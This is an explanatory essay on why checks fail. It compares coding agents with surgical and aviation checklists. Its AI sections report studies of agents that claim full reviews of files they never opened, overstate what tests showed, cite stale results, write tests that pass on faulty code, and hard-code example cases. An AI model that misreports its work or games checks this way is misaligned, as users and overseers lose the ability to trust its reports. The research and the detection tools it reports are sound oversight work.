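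A year later the team merges 2,000 changes, of which 100 have a serious fault when submitted. The hurried reviewers catch 60. Fewer people now understand the code, so the team notices and reverts 10 of the other 40. The revert rate is still 0.5%, but the reviewers' sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 60%. The number of serious faults left in the product each month has risen from 5 to 30.

The company's data don't show that this happened there. Flat rates could also mean that AI tools wrote code with fewer faults or that the automated reviewers caught what people missed. He and colleagues found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out problems that develop more slowly, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

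Reviewers also don't seem to have treated AI-written changes more casually than others. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. The strain apparently came from the total volume of work and affected reviews of all code.

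Evidence from other projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without any explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it examined were merged faster on average than human ones, but those from four of the agents attracted more comments. The extra comments could mean that reviewers were more careful, or that the code had more problems.

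The broadest comparison, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), covers 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few very active AI users accounted for much of it. But human comments per thousand lines of code were falling, which is consistent with reviewers giving each line less attention.

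Comments and approvals can show that reviewers are doing less visible work, but not how many faults they now miss. A company could find out by planting known faults in a sample of pull requests, as long as it removed any missed ones before releasing the product.

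## Unperformed and ineffective checks by coding agents

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a reversed discount rule in an online shop's price function and run all the tests. The agent edits the function and reports that all tests pass.

That report could mislead her in four ways. The agent may not have run any tests (an unperformed check). It may have run only the two tests for the price function and skipped the hundreds for the rest of the shop (a partial check). It may have run every test and then edited the function again (a stale check). Or it may have run every test on the final code and missed that an order of exactly £100 still gets no discount, because no test covers that amount (an ineffective check).

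The transcript would reveal a missing test run, a partial one or a late edit, but not the £100 fault, because in that case the report matches the transcript.

### Files that the agent never opened

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured unperformed checks with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. The tasks are to audit the security of a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service is ready for release, vet 240 mathematical proofs, and turn a software team's backlog into a plan for its next sprint. Each task involves between 100 and 519 files, which together are short enough for each model to take in at once. The prompt also asks the agent to report how it scoped its review.

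Smyth and colleagues ran each task 20 times with each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

They counted a file as "touched" if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the output of one of the agent's tools. This rule was lenient. An agent could get credit for a 300-line file by reading only its first line, or by running a keyword search that happened to return a line from it. Reading by subagents, which are separate AI sessions that do part of the task and report back, also counted. A filename in a directory listing did not.

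Even under this rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. They read every unique line in only 19.3% of runs. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, they read less than half of the lines.

Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each agent's report with a list of the files the agent had and had not touched. Smyth and colleagues had also planted one to four faults in each task, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off.

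| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | Planted faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left a file untouched and admitted the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left a file untouched and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left a file untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims a complete review or doesn't disclose that the review was incomplete. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews came with a misleading report, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Counting nondisclosure matters because Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 100 runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but left files unread without mentioning it in another 54.

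Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Unread material explains much of this difference. Agents reported a planted fault 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in their tools' output, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. The ratio also reflects the mix of tasks, because faults were harder to find in some tasks than in others. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most faults, probably in part because many of those admissions came from the proof review, where faults were especially hard to detect. Users could still learn from an honest report that they needed to look further, even though honesty did not mean that the agent had reviewed the files well.

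The 67.9% figure should not be applied to everyday coding tasks. Smyth and colleagues deliberately used large, nested folders with evidence scattered across files, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

In a second experiment, they required six of the models to use subagents in 600 runs and prohibited subagents in another 600. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 and raised the share of planted faults that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. However, the share of incomplete reviews that had misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

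Users would still have received fewer misleading reports overall, 183 compared with 276. But the number of reports in which the agent admitted a gap fell from 66 to 12, so a user whose review was incomplete was less likely to be warned. The two groups of incomplete reviews are not strictly comparable, because delegation had made many otherwise incomplete reviews complete. The warnings may be missing because the main agent does not know what its subagents skipped. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5 (the developer's account of how it tested the model) that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

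### Claims that go beyond the check

Agents more often do some real checking and then overstate what it showed, at least in the cases that users notice. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations between developers and agents in public software projects. It began with 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. The others misreported a result, credited evidence to the wrong thing or gave a faulty technical explanation, and a few claims fell into more than one group.

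In one case, a user's program hung whenever it started with a certain plugin. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested it with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the program that used none of its real services. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the program should "start normally". The user tried the program at once, and it hung again.

In another case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted to update had not changed. The agent had actually run the tests, but they did not check whether the upload had reached the right repository.

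Agents can also discard the part of a result that matters. One agent ran a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, but filtered the output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". The only line left showed that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", although that line did not show whether the tool had found errors. A later run found a formatting error.

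Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent in the plugin case could have reported its test accurately by writing that the plugin started with a mock client and that startup in the real program still needed to be checked. The report would be one sentence longer, but the agent would still get credit for the test and the user would know what to try next.

Without such a statement, the user has to find the problem and get the agent to deal with it. In the challenged cases, this took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were 3 messages and 5.6 minutes, so a few long disputes raised the averages.

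An agent can also reach the right verdict and still misdescribe the evidence for it. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) gave two models records of software tests and asked what the records established. All 122 answers the models delivered had the correct verdict, but in 16 of them the models misreported facts from the records, and in another 11 they claimed more than the records supported.

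Sometimes the software that runs the tests produces the false assurance. Gao examined a helper script that relies on npm, a common tool for running JavaScript tests. When npm was missing, the script could finish with the message "all tests clean" without having started any tests. Gao created this condition on purpose, so the example doesn't show how often it happens. An agent that repeated the message would be reporting an unperformed check as successful.

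### Results from an earlier version

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) includes stale checks among six ways agents failed to verify their own work. The researchers gave six models 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how a structure such as a plate or beam responds to a load. The agents could run and revise their code before submitting it. Hamdi and colleagues then examined all 249 submissions that failed an independent evaluation.

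One of their categories is "unverified post-test modification", in which the agent changes the code after its last test and then submits it. It was less common than inadequate test coverage, which they found in 73.1% of the failed submissions.

One of the two systems that ran the agents had a rule meant to ensure some testing. An agent could submit only if it had run some code and the most recent run had ended without an error. As Hamdi and colleagues describe it, the rule did not require the submitted code to be the code from that run, so an agent could run one version and submit another.

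The study covers only 249 incorrect submissions. It leaves out untested late changes that turned out to be correct, so it cannot show how often agents make such changes. Categorising the cases also required difficult judgements. Three AI models labelled each case independently and agreed completely on only 104 of the 249, and a fourth model decided the rest.

A check can also be out of date even if nobody has edited anything since it was run. In one of Yang's cases, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy". The system had passed a health check, but the result listed an older version, and the new one had not yet started. In another case, an agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR", but the team had merged the pull request more than an hour before the fix existed.

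Yang and colleagues classified only 12 of the 339 challenged claims (3.5%) as crediting work or results to the wrong version. Stale checks may be more common than that, since users are unlikely to challenge one unless something visibly breaks.

### Tests that pass although the fault remains

Gao describes a repair in which the agent ran the right test on the final code and the test passed, but the requested operation still did not work. The agent was fixing a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. When a program writes text, the computer may hold it back and display it later, unless the program calls "flush" to send it immediately. Django passes the output of its commands through a wrapper, and calling flush on the wrapper had no effect, so a message such as "Working..." might not appear until the work was over.

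The wrapper's flush method should pass the request on to the underlying output. An agent using the model Qwen3-Coder-30B left that method as it was and added a flush to every write instead. In simplified form, its repair and a correct one look like this:

```
# The agent's repair
def write(self, text):
    self._out.write(text)
    self._out.flush()

# A correct repair
def flush(self):
    if hasattr(self._out, "flush"):
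        self._out.flush()
```

Django's own test for this fault replaces the underlying output with a mock that records whether anything has flushed it. The test then does the following:

```
stdout.write('Working...')
stdout.flush()
stdout.write('OK')
assert underlying_flush.called
```

With the agent's repair, the test's first line writes the text and also flushes the underlying output, and the mock records the flush. The second line calls the wrapper's flush, which still does nothing. The third line writes and flushes again. The last line checks only that a flush happened at some point, so the test passes.

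Gao traced both recorded flushes to the writes. When Gao cleared the mock's record after a write and then called flush, the agent's repair failed, while the official repair and another model's passed.

Many users might not notice the difference, because text they write through the wrapper now appears immediately anyway. But the agent's repair also introduced a new fault. Django used to work with output objects that accept text but have no flush method, and after the repair it stopped with an error when given one.

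Even with correct code, the test can pass without calling flush, the operation it is supposed to check. Gao deleted the test's call to flush, and the official repair still passed. Python apparently flushes the output when it discards the wrapper at the end, and the test counts that flush too.

This is one fault and one repair by a fairly small model, so we cannot infer from it how often such repairs occur. But running the tests more diligently would not have exposed the problem, because the agent had run the specified test on the final version, and the repair also passed the additional official tests that Gao had selected.

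Agents also write ineffective tests. In a separate search, Gao found five repair attempts in which a test script used a stand-in for the relevant part of the program. The scripts passed on the repaired code, but they also passed on the original, faulty code. A developer can catch this by running a new test before the repair as well as after it, because a test that passes both times cannot show that the repair worked.

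Hamdi and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the failed submissions they examined. In 70.3% of them, the agents relied on generic consistency checks, which an incorrect program can pass. In 28.5%, the tests shared an error with the code. For example, an agent might misunderstand a formula and use it both to write the program and to calculate the expected answer.

A model that writes correct code does not necessarily write good tests. In a separate part of the study, Hamdi and colleagues had 15 models write a program or a test in one attempt, without running anything. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program in 87.1% of attempts, the highest rate. But on average, 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the deliberately faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate for tests, at 82.6%.

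Good results on a few visible examples can also be misleading. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other AI agents for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs. When building from scratch, a coding agent could try its product on two example cases, and the researchers then tested it on six hidden ones. In 11 runs, the finished product scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but these products averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One coding agent had written the two examples into its product.

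Agents can overlook a fault in a file they have read. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one flawed proof from their review task and asked it to sign the proof off. When the model approved the proof, it described the faulty step as if it were correct, adding a condition that is in the standard argument but was missing from this proof. It also reported checking the argument line by line and finding every step justified, although the faulty step had no justification. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one in front of it. The error resembles that of the pilots who looked at a wrongly set control and saw the setting they expected, although nobody has shown that the causes are the same.

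### How often reports are wrong

To estimate how common inaccurate reports are in ordinary use, Yang and colleagues took a separate sample of 435 work reports, one per session. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

They call a claim "unfaithful" if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what the records establish, so some of these claims may have been true. They left claims unresolved when the evidence was missing, and some of those may have been false. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and the results may differ inside companies.

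Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed far more sessions, 20,574, but counted only problems that made a developer object. They identified 16,118 such episodes and classed 22.58% of them, about 3,640, as inaccurate self-reporting, mostly premature claims of success. At most 18% of the sessions therefore contained such an episode. The count omits cases in which developers believed a false report or fixed the problem without objecting.

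Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the complaints over time, but the overall rate of complaints per message fell, so it did not necessarily become more frequent. The increase in share was not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues looked separately at agents inside code editors and agents on the command line.

Wang and colleagues checked the coding agents' final reports against their transcripts, products and feedback. The records contradicted a claim of completion in 6 of 42 reports on building a new agent and 3 of 19 on improving an existing one. They contradicted none of the reports in which agents admitted partial failure.

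| Study | What the percentage is a share of | Share with a misleading or inaccurate report |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviews that left a file untouched | 80.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Sampled work reports | 37.24% |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes in which a developer objected | 22.58% |
| Wang and colleagues | Final reports on new or improved agents | 14.8% (9 of 61) |

These figures differ largely because the researchers counted different things. Smyth's 80.4%, for example, excludes every run in which the agent touched all the files. Misleading reports made up 54.6% of all 1,140 runs. The studies are also not fully independent, because Yang's sessions come from one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used, and Yang's 339 challenged claims come from problems that Tang's team had already identified.

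Wang's figure is the lowest, although most of the products were poor. A coding agent could accurately report a high score on its two example cases even if its product failed nearly everything else. In a third group of tasks, coding agents added features to existing AI agents. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered a modified agent, that agent reported outcomes that its own records contradicted. One was supposed to produce five categories of output but left four of them empty in every hidden case and still declared its work complete.

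AI developers have begun to track the problem too. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in GPT-5.6's coding traffic. OpenAI had earlier reported reducing o3's false claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. This doesn't show that the training was useless, because nobody tested the same models without it, and the OverclaimBench tasks, unlike the training tasks, were possible to complete.

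These studies compare agents' reports with records of their actions, so they do not establish that any agent intended to deceive. The same mismatch could also arise if an agent lost track of which files it had opened, or if training favoured confident reports.

The comparison can be partly automated. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and compare each with the transcript up to that point. It checks for the kinds of error found in the 339 challenged claims and returns a verdict on each claim, with evidence and reasons. For example, it flagged an agent's claim of "infinite scroll" for a list that had a "Load more" button.

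On 2,356 human-labelled claims, FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When Yang and colleagues simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that about a fifth of the claims, roughly 480, were unfaithful. FaithDetector would therefore have missed about 60 and raised about 40 false alarms. Some false alarms came from excessive strictness. For example, it flagged an agent for not checking that a file existed, although the installation command normally creates that file.

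FaithDetector can check a claim only against the transcript. If the agent in the Django case had reported only that the specified test passed, the claim would have been faithful and the detector should not have flagged it.

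## Ownership, time and authority to stop

Some teams keep checking properly while others with much the same list do not, as Pickering and colleagues found in five UK hospitals. Researchers often attribute this difference to ownership, time and authority to stop. The people who use a list have ownership if they know why each item is there and can change it. They have time if the check comes when the team can attend to it. They have authority if even a junior member can halt the work without penalty.

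### Ownership

A nurse who knows that the antibiotic has to be in the patient's tissue at the first cut will see that a dose given two hours ago is a problem. If she knows only that she has to tick the box, she may accept any "yes". Letting staff change the list should also help, because they can remove a pointless item instead of getting used to ticking it falsely.

In *Effective surgical safety checklist implementation* (2011), Conley, Singer and colleagues interviewed surgeons and the leaders responsible for introducing the checklist at five hospitals in Washington State. Staff accepted the checklist and used it thoroughly when these leaders explained persuasively why the hospital wanted it and showed them how to use it. Without this explanation and guidance, staff became frustrated, lost interest and eventually abandoned the checklist, even though the hospital required it.

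The interviewees may already have known how well adoption of the checklist had gone, which could have influenced their accounts. An explanation looks persuasive in hindsight if people accepted it, and any leader would have seemed effective if the surgeons had liked the idea from the start.

The best-known success came from Michigan, where 103 intensive care units joined a programme to prevent bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, tubes that run through a large vein to near the heart. Each unit used a checklist of five practices, such as washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine. Within 18 months, the units' average reported infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use.

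Bosk, Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2009), two of whom had helped to run the programme, disagreed with newspapers that credited its results to the checklist. Their paper, *Reality check for checklists*, points out that the programme also recruited advocates inside each hospital, secured resources from management, shifted power between professions and gave units feedback on their results. Nichols, in an article with the same title, quotes their view of what a simple checklist can achieve: "on its own, not much". Bosk and colleagues also doubted the usual comparison with pilots, because hospital work seemed to them closer to baggage handling, in which items of every size and shape, often in poor condition, go through complicated transfers.

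*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) later explained in more detail why the programme succeeded. Many intensive care staff had regarded these infections as a normal part of the work. To change their minds, the programme's leaders told them about Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also sent each unit its own infection rate alongside those of the other units, which showed that some were doing much better. The leaders required every unit to adopt certain practices, but each unit wrote its own checklist around them.

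England then tried to repeat the result in more than 200 intensive care units. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) interviewed 98 staff and observed 19 units for *Explaining Matching Michigan*. Infections fell at similar rates in units with the programme and in control units. Staff saw the programme as a regulator's initiative imposed from above, and Dixon-Woods and colleagues judged that only one of the units they studied had truly transformed its practice.

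The English result could mean that ownership matters and England lacked it, or that the programme added little to an improvement already under way. Ownership is hard to test as an explanation, as poor use was in Ontario, because it can fit both success and failure.

Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013), in *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*, observed 100 operations at each of two similar, neighbouring hospitals in Auckland. One had introduced the WHO checklist as part of the original eight-hospital study. The other had independently worked the checklist into its existing practice and might be expected to have more ownership of it, but it did fewer checks.

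| Part of the checklist carried out | WHO study hospital | Neighbouring hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 96% | 31% |
| Time-out | 99% | 48% |
| Sign-out | 22% | 9% |

However, at least two of the three professional groups (surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses) took part in the sign-in and time-out more often at the neighbouring hospital. Hannam and colleagues think engagement was better there because the three groups shared the job of leading the checklist, while nurses always led it at the study hospital. A skipped time-out can't reveal a fault, so each time-out at the neighbouring hospital would have had to be about twice as likely to reveal one for both hospitals to find faults in the same share of operations. Nobody measured whether it was. The comparison also involves only two hospitals, which differed in more than who had designed the procedure.

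Staff who can change a checklist can also remove the parts that matter. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* reports interviews with 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, most of whom said they had modified the checklist considerably, often to fit what staff already did. They changed who had to be present for each part and sometimes moved parts out of the operating room, so the conversation the checklist was meant to start may never have happened. Staff at small hospitals were more likely to drop the introductions. The interviewees considered these changes necessary and did not worry about what the checklist might have lost.

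Many of the same people complained that management had imposed the checklist on them and should have involved staff in adapting it. A hospital can therefore change its checklist a great deal without giving most staff any ownership of it. These changes may not appear in the written checklist, which could be why so few Ontario hospitals appeared to have customised theirs. The researchers had invited more than 900 people, and those who agreed to talk may have held unusually strong views.

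Other adaptations make a check more likely to find a fault. *Factors that drive team participation in surgical safety checks* (Gillespie, Withers and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with staff at a large Australian hospital. Heart surgery staff had added an item about pacing wires, which should not leave the operating room with the patient. One surgeon delayed the time-out until the patient was fully in position, because it is easy to confuse left and right while positioning the head. Some staff also warned that a team has to balance such changes against covering the same items every time.

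Michigan compromised by standardizing the five essential practices and leaving the rest to each unit. This worked partly because there was good evidence for each practice. It is harder to copy in surgery, where researchers still don't know which items a hospital can change without making the checklist less effective.

People can also believe in a checklist without paying attention to it. In *Surgical checklists*, O'Connor, Reddin and colleagues (2013) surveyed 107 operating room staff at an Irish hospital. In all three professions surveyed, staff most often answered "strongly agree" to the statement that failing to use the checklist is poor professional practice. The most common response to the statement that everyone stops and listens during the checklist was "strongly disagree".

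### Time

The timing of a check often matters more than its length. A two-minute time-out is long enough to establish whether the patient has had antibiotics, but an anaesthetist who is busy with the patient's airway may answer from habit because he can't spare the attention to look at the chart. If the coordinator waits until the anaesthetist is free, he can look before he answers.

At the Irish hospital, staff generally did the later checks after the patient was asleep, when the anaesthetist was busy. Six anaesthetists, and no one from the other professions, complained about the timing in their survey comments. Anaesthetists also had a more negative view than the other professions of how consistently staff used the checklist. O'Connor and colleagues suggest doing the checks before the anaesthetic, when the patient could sometimes take part too.

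Gillespie and colleagues observed ten surgical teams for about 35 hours. The time-out was the only part of the checklist that involved everyone, and the only pause when the whole team was together with the patient. Anaesthetic nurses did most of the sign-in while the anaesthetists did their own checks, and only the nurses assisting the surgery did the sign-out. Staff had different ideas about when the sign-out should start, and they had competing tasks.

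Teams left items out even when everyone was present. At the time-out, they always confirmed the patient and the procedure, but they confirmed the site in only 60% of cases and discussed concerns about the patient in 50% and critical steps in 40%. The observer never heard a team confirm that the equipment was available and sterile. These percentages are rough because there were only ten teams, but they suggest that having the whole team pause together is not enough to make them go through every item.

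*A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* (Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods, 2013) drew on 112 hours of observation and 39 interviews at two UK university hospitals and one in a low-income African country. In the UK hospitals, staff used the checklist in every operation the researchers saw and filled in the whole form. But they often kept preparing equipment during the time-out, and often did the sign-in together with the time-out, when the patient was already unconscious and could not confirm anything.

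Staff had much less time at the African hospital, where shifts lasted up to 36 hours and they sometimes abandoned the checklist during emergencies or staff shortages. A nurse who did fill it in usually worked alone and might tick items well before or after the right moment. For example, one form had the specimen marked as correctly labelled while it was still inside the patient.

More time would not have solved all of these problems. The hospital had no pens for marking the skin, yet the forms always recorded the surgical site as marked. The staff could not honestly tick that box, just as a software team cannot honestly tick an infeasible item in its definition of done.

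The researchers' presence apparently also led staff at the African hospital to use the checklist more often. Over two weeks, its use rose from a few operations to all of them, but staff did not complete more of its items.

Airlines can rearrange work more easily than hospitals because much of a flight follows a predictable sequence. Even so, *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions* (Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi, 2001) reports that crews observed preparing for scheduled flights faced many varied interruptions.

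*Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002) describes how US Airways moved competing tasks away from the moments when pilots most need to watch the aircraft. The airline asked crews to discuss the approach before starting their descent when possible. It replaced an announcement to passengers at 10,000 feet with two chimes. When taxiing toward an active runway, both pilots had to make sure the aircraft had stopped or was cleared to cross before either returned to tasks such as programming the flight computer. The airline also renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring", to describe what that pilot should be doing.

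The airline's observers had found that crews who discussed the approach after starting the descent made 1.6 times more errors during the descent, approach and landing than crews who discussed it earlier. The late discussion may have distracted them. But a crew already behind on its tasks, perhaps because of bad weather or a late change of runway, will probably both discuss the approach late and make more errors. An airline could separate the two explanations by asking randomly chosen crews in a simulator to hold the discussion late.

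Sumwalt and colleagues also cite a study of incident reports in which 89% of monitoring errors occurred while pilots were doing something else. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often pilots notice problems while doing something else. Sumwalt and colleagues had not yet compared pilots' monitoring before and after the new procedures. Two of the three worked for US Airways, and one of those two also represented the pilots' union that helped develop the programme.

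The main difficulty with checking at a quiet moment is that it may be too early. A surgical team that confirms the site before the anaesthetic can do so calmly and with the patient's help, but the surgeon may not have arrived, and the team may later lose track of left and right when it turns the patient over. The Denver crew had a similar problem when it checked its fuel before the fuel was on board. A team may therefore need to check some facts twice, or wait until a busier moment to check the few that can change at the last minute.

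### Authority to stop

A nurse told Gillespie and colleagues about an anaesthetist who took an emergency patient into the operating room late at night without speaking to the other staff, and gave him a sedative. The nurses then read the patient's consent form, saw that it was wrong and objected. Noticing the error would not have helped the patient if the nurses had felt unable to object.

A lack of authority can also undermine a check before anyone finds a fault. Suppose a surgeon refuses to take part in the time-out, as some did in the UK hospitals and in Canada. If the nurse can't hold the operation, she can either leave the boxes blank and explain later why it went ahead, or tick them anyway. One surgeon told the Canadian researchers that nurses tended to tick the boxes for this reason. If this happens often, she may also stop looking for faults she can't act on.

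Staff often describe this kind of pressure in the interviews and surveys. Canadian nurses were reluctant to direct surgeons. Nurses in the Irish survey commonly agreed that a lack of assertiveness was a barrier to using the checklist, and one respondent mentioned intimidation by senior staff. Aveling and colleagues found that hierarchy obstructed the checklist at all three hospitals they studied, most severely at the African one. Staff there could also feel that an honest record put them at legal or professional risk, which encouraged them to write down checks that nobody had done.

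The Michigan programme deliberately gave nurses authority over catheter insertions. It asked that a nurse watch each one, record whether the doctor followed the checklist, and stop the procedure if not. Nurses feared that doctors would react angrily, and doctors feared looking stupid in front of colleagues. The programme's leaders encouraged senior doctors to ask nurses to challenge them, and told nurses to phone the leaders if a doctor insisted on continuing.

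No nurse ever phoned. Nurses may still have been too afraid to use their new power, but some reported that threatening to call had been enough to make a doctor stop. Some doctors phoned to complain that the programme was stirring up revolution among the nurses, so at least those doctors thought something had changed.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues believe that strong evidence for the five practices protected the nurses. A nurse who stopped a doctor for not washing his hands could cite research instead of defending her own judgement. She would have less protection if she stopped an operation because the patient looked unwell or the surgeon's plan seemed odd. Yet the surgical checklist's open questions are meant to bring out such worries.

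Sources also disagree about who should lead a check if juniors are to speak. The patient-safety organisation ECRI (2014) describes a hospital that gave the job to the circulating nurse, on the grounds that a surgeon in charge would reinforce the hierarchy and discourage others from raising concerns. The Canadian interviewees recommended that surgeons lead, because other doctors resisted nurses. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* cites a study that tried a third arrangement, in which each team member led the part closest to their own role. Completion of all items rose from 54%, when surgeons had led, to 97%, and the improvement lasted at least 18 months. The choice of leader can therefore greatly affect how much of a list people complete, but completion rates don't show whether junior members became more willing to stop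 an operation.

Sumwalt and colleagues report that the NTSB reviewed 37 airline accidents caused by crews and found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84% of them. The NTSB counted 70 such failures, and 53 of them were failures to catch an error that helped cause the accident. Like first officers' lower error-trapping rate, these figures combine pilots who noticed nothing with pilots who noticed and kept quiet, and only the second group needed more authority.

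Airlines have long tried to make it easier for junior pilots to speak up, mainly through crew resource management, which is training in teamwork and communication. Sumwalt and colleagues say it has generally made crews better at challenging one another, though many courses teach little about how to monitor. Hayes notes in *Surgical Safety Checklist* that accident rates fell in most parts of aviation after the training was introduced, but that no controlled evidence shows it was the cause.

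Authority alone may not help, mainly because a rule can't remove the ordinary consequences of using it. A hospital can promise not to discipline a nurse who stops an operation, but she will still have to work with the surgeon the next day. If she was wrong, she has also delayed a sick patient's operation and made her next objection harder to raise. Michigan's leaders seem to have understood this, since in addition to the rule they relied on outside support and on senior doctors inviting challenges.

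### Deliberate changes and after-the-fact explanations

Most of this evidence comes from asking people why a check worked or failed after they knew the result. The account of Michigan has this weakness too, although the programme was a deliberate change. Dixon-Woods and colleagues based their explanation on the programme's plans and its leaders' recollections, without fieldwork in the units, and two of the five authors had led the programme. They acknowledge that units reported their own infection rates and could have made them look better. A later comparison found that deaths fell in participating units relative to units outside the programme, which gives some reassurance that the improvement was real but does not show which part of the programme produced it.

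The programme changed ownership, authority, feedback, equipment and contact between hospitals at the same time. For example, each unit put everything needed for a catheter insertion on one cart. This may have prevented infections simply because doctors no longer had to improvise when something was missing.

Researchers have deliberately changed some narrower conditions. O'Connor and colleagues cite the study of who leads the checklist and another in which training raised checklist use from 8% to 97%. Training is part of ownership to the extent that it explains the items, but it doesn't give anyone the power to change them. O'Connor and colleagues also cite a French hospital where use fell from 88% to 76% during the first year, so an early figure may not last. US Airways deliberately changed the timing of tasks but had not yet published a comparison. Researchers in the Auckland and Australian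 studies only observed existing conditions.

None of these studies varied ownership, time or authority alone and counted the faults the check caught. The mechanism is most certain for time, because a person busy with one task is less able to examine something else. The logical case for authority is also strong, since a fault that nobody can act on will remain, but it is less clear how often people stay quiet out of fear rather than because they failed to notice the fault. The evidence for ownership is the most mixed, especially where ownership includes the freedom to rewrite the list.

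Simulated operations could test two of the conditions at once. The researchers would omit an antibiotic dose in every session. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would do the time-out while the anaesthetist was busy with the airway, and the other half once the anaesthetist was free. Within each half, some surgeons would begin by telling the nurses to stop them if anything seemed wrong, and the others would not. The researchers would record separately who noticed the missing dose, who mentioned it and whether the team gave the drug before the first cut.

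## Independent checking and reliance on another's sign-off

A nurse who is free to stop an operation still has to notice a problem her colleagues missed. She is more likely to notice it if her check is independent, meaning that she does not start from the first worker's answer or reasoning, or share that worker's interest in the result. Adding a second person does not guarantee an independent check.

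### Separate information, command and interest

The most precise definition of independence comes from software engineering. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems, software and hardware, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence (Sion and April, 2026, *Who Verifies the Builder?*). The current edition sets requirements that vary by integrity level (IEEE, 2024).

*Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter in a National Academies report on Space Shuttle software, defines the same three kinds of independence. Checkers have technical independence if they took no part in building the software and form their own understanding of the problem. They should also use their own test tools, or test any shared ones, because a faulty shared tool can hide the same error from both teams. Checkers have managerial independence if they belong to a separate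 organisation and decide for themselves what to examine, how and when to examine it, and which problems to pursue. They have financial independence if someone outside the project controls their budget, so that the project's managers cannot take the money when the schedule slips.

The checker needs information, a chain of command and interests that are separate from those of the people or agents whose work it checks. Interests include more than money, since a checker with a secure budget may still badly want the project to finish on time. Sion and April replace financial independence with "incentive independence" when they adapt the standard to AI agents. A checking agent that earns a reward whenever the software passes has the same incentive as the agent that wrote it.

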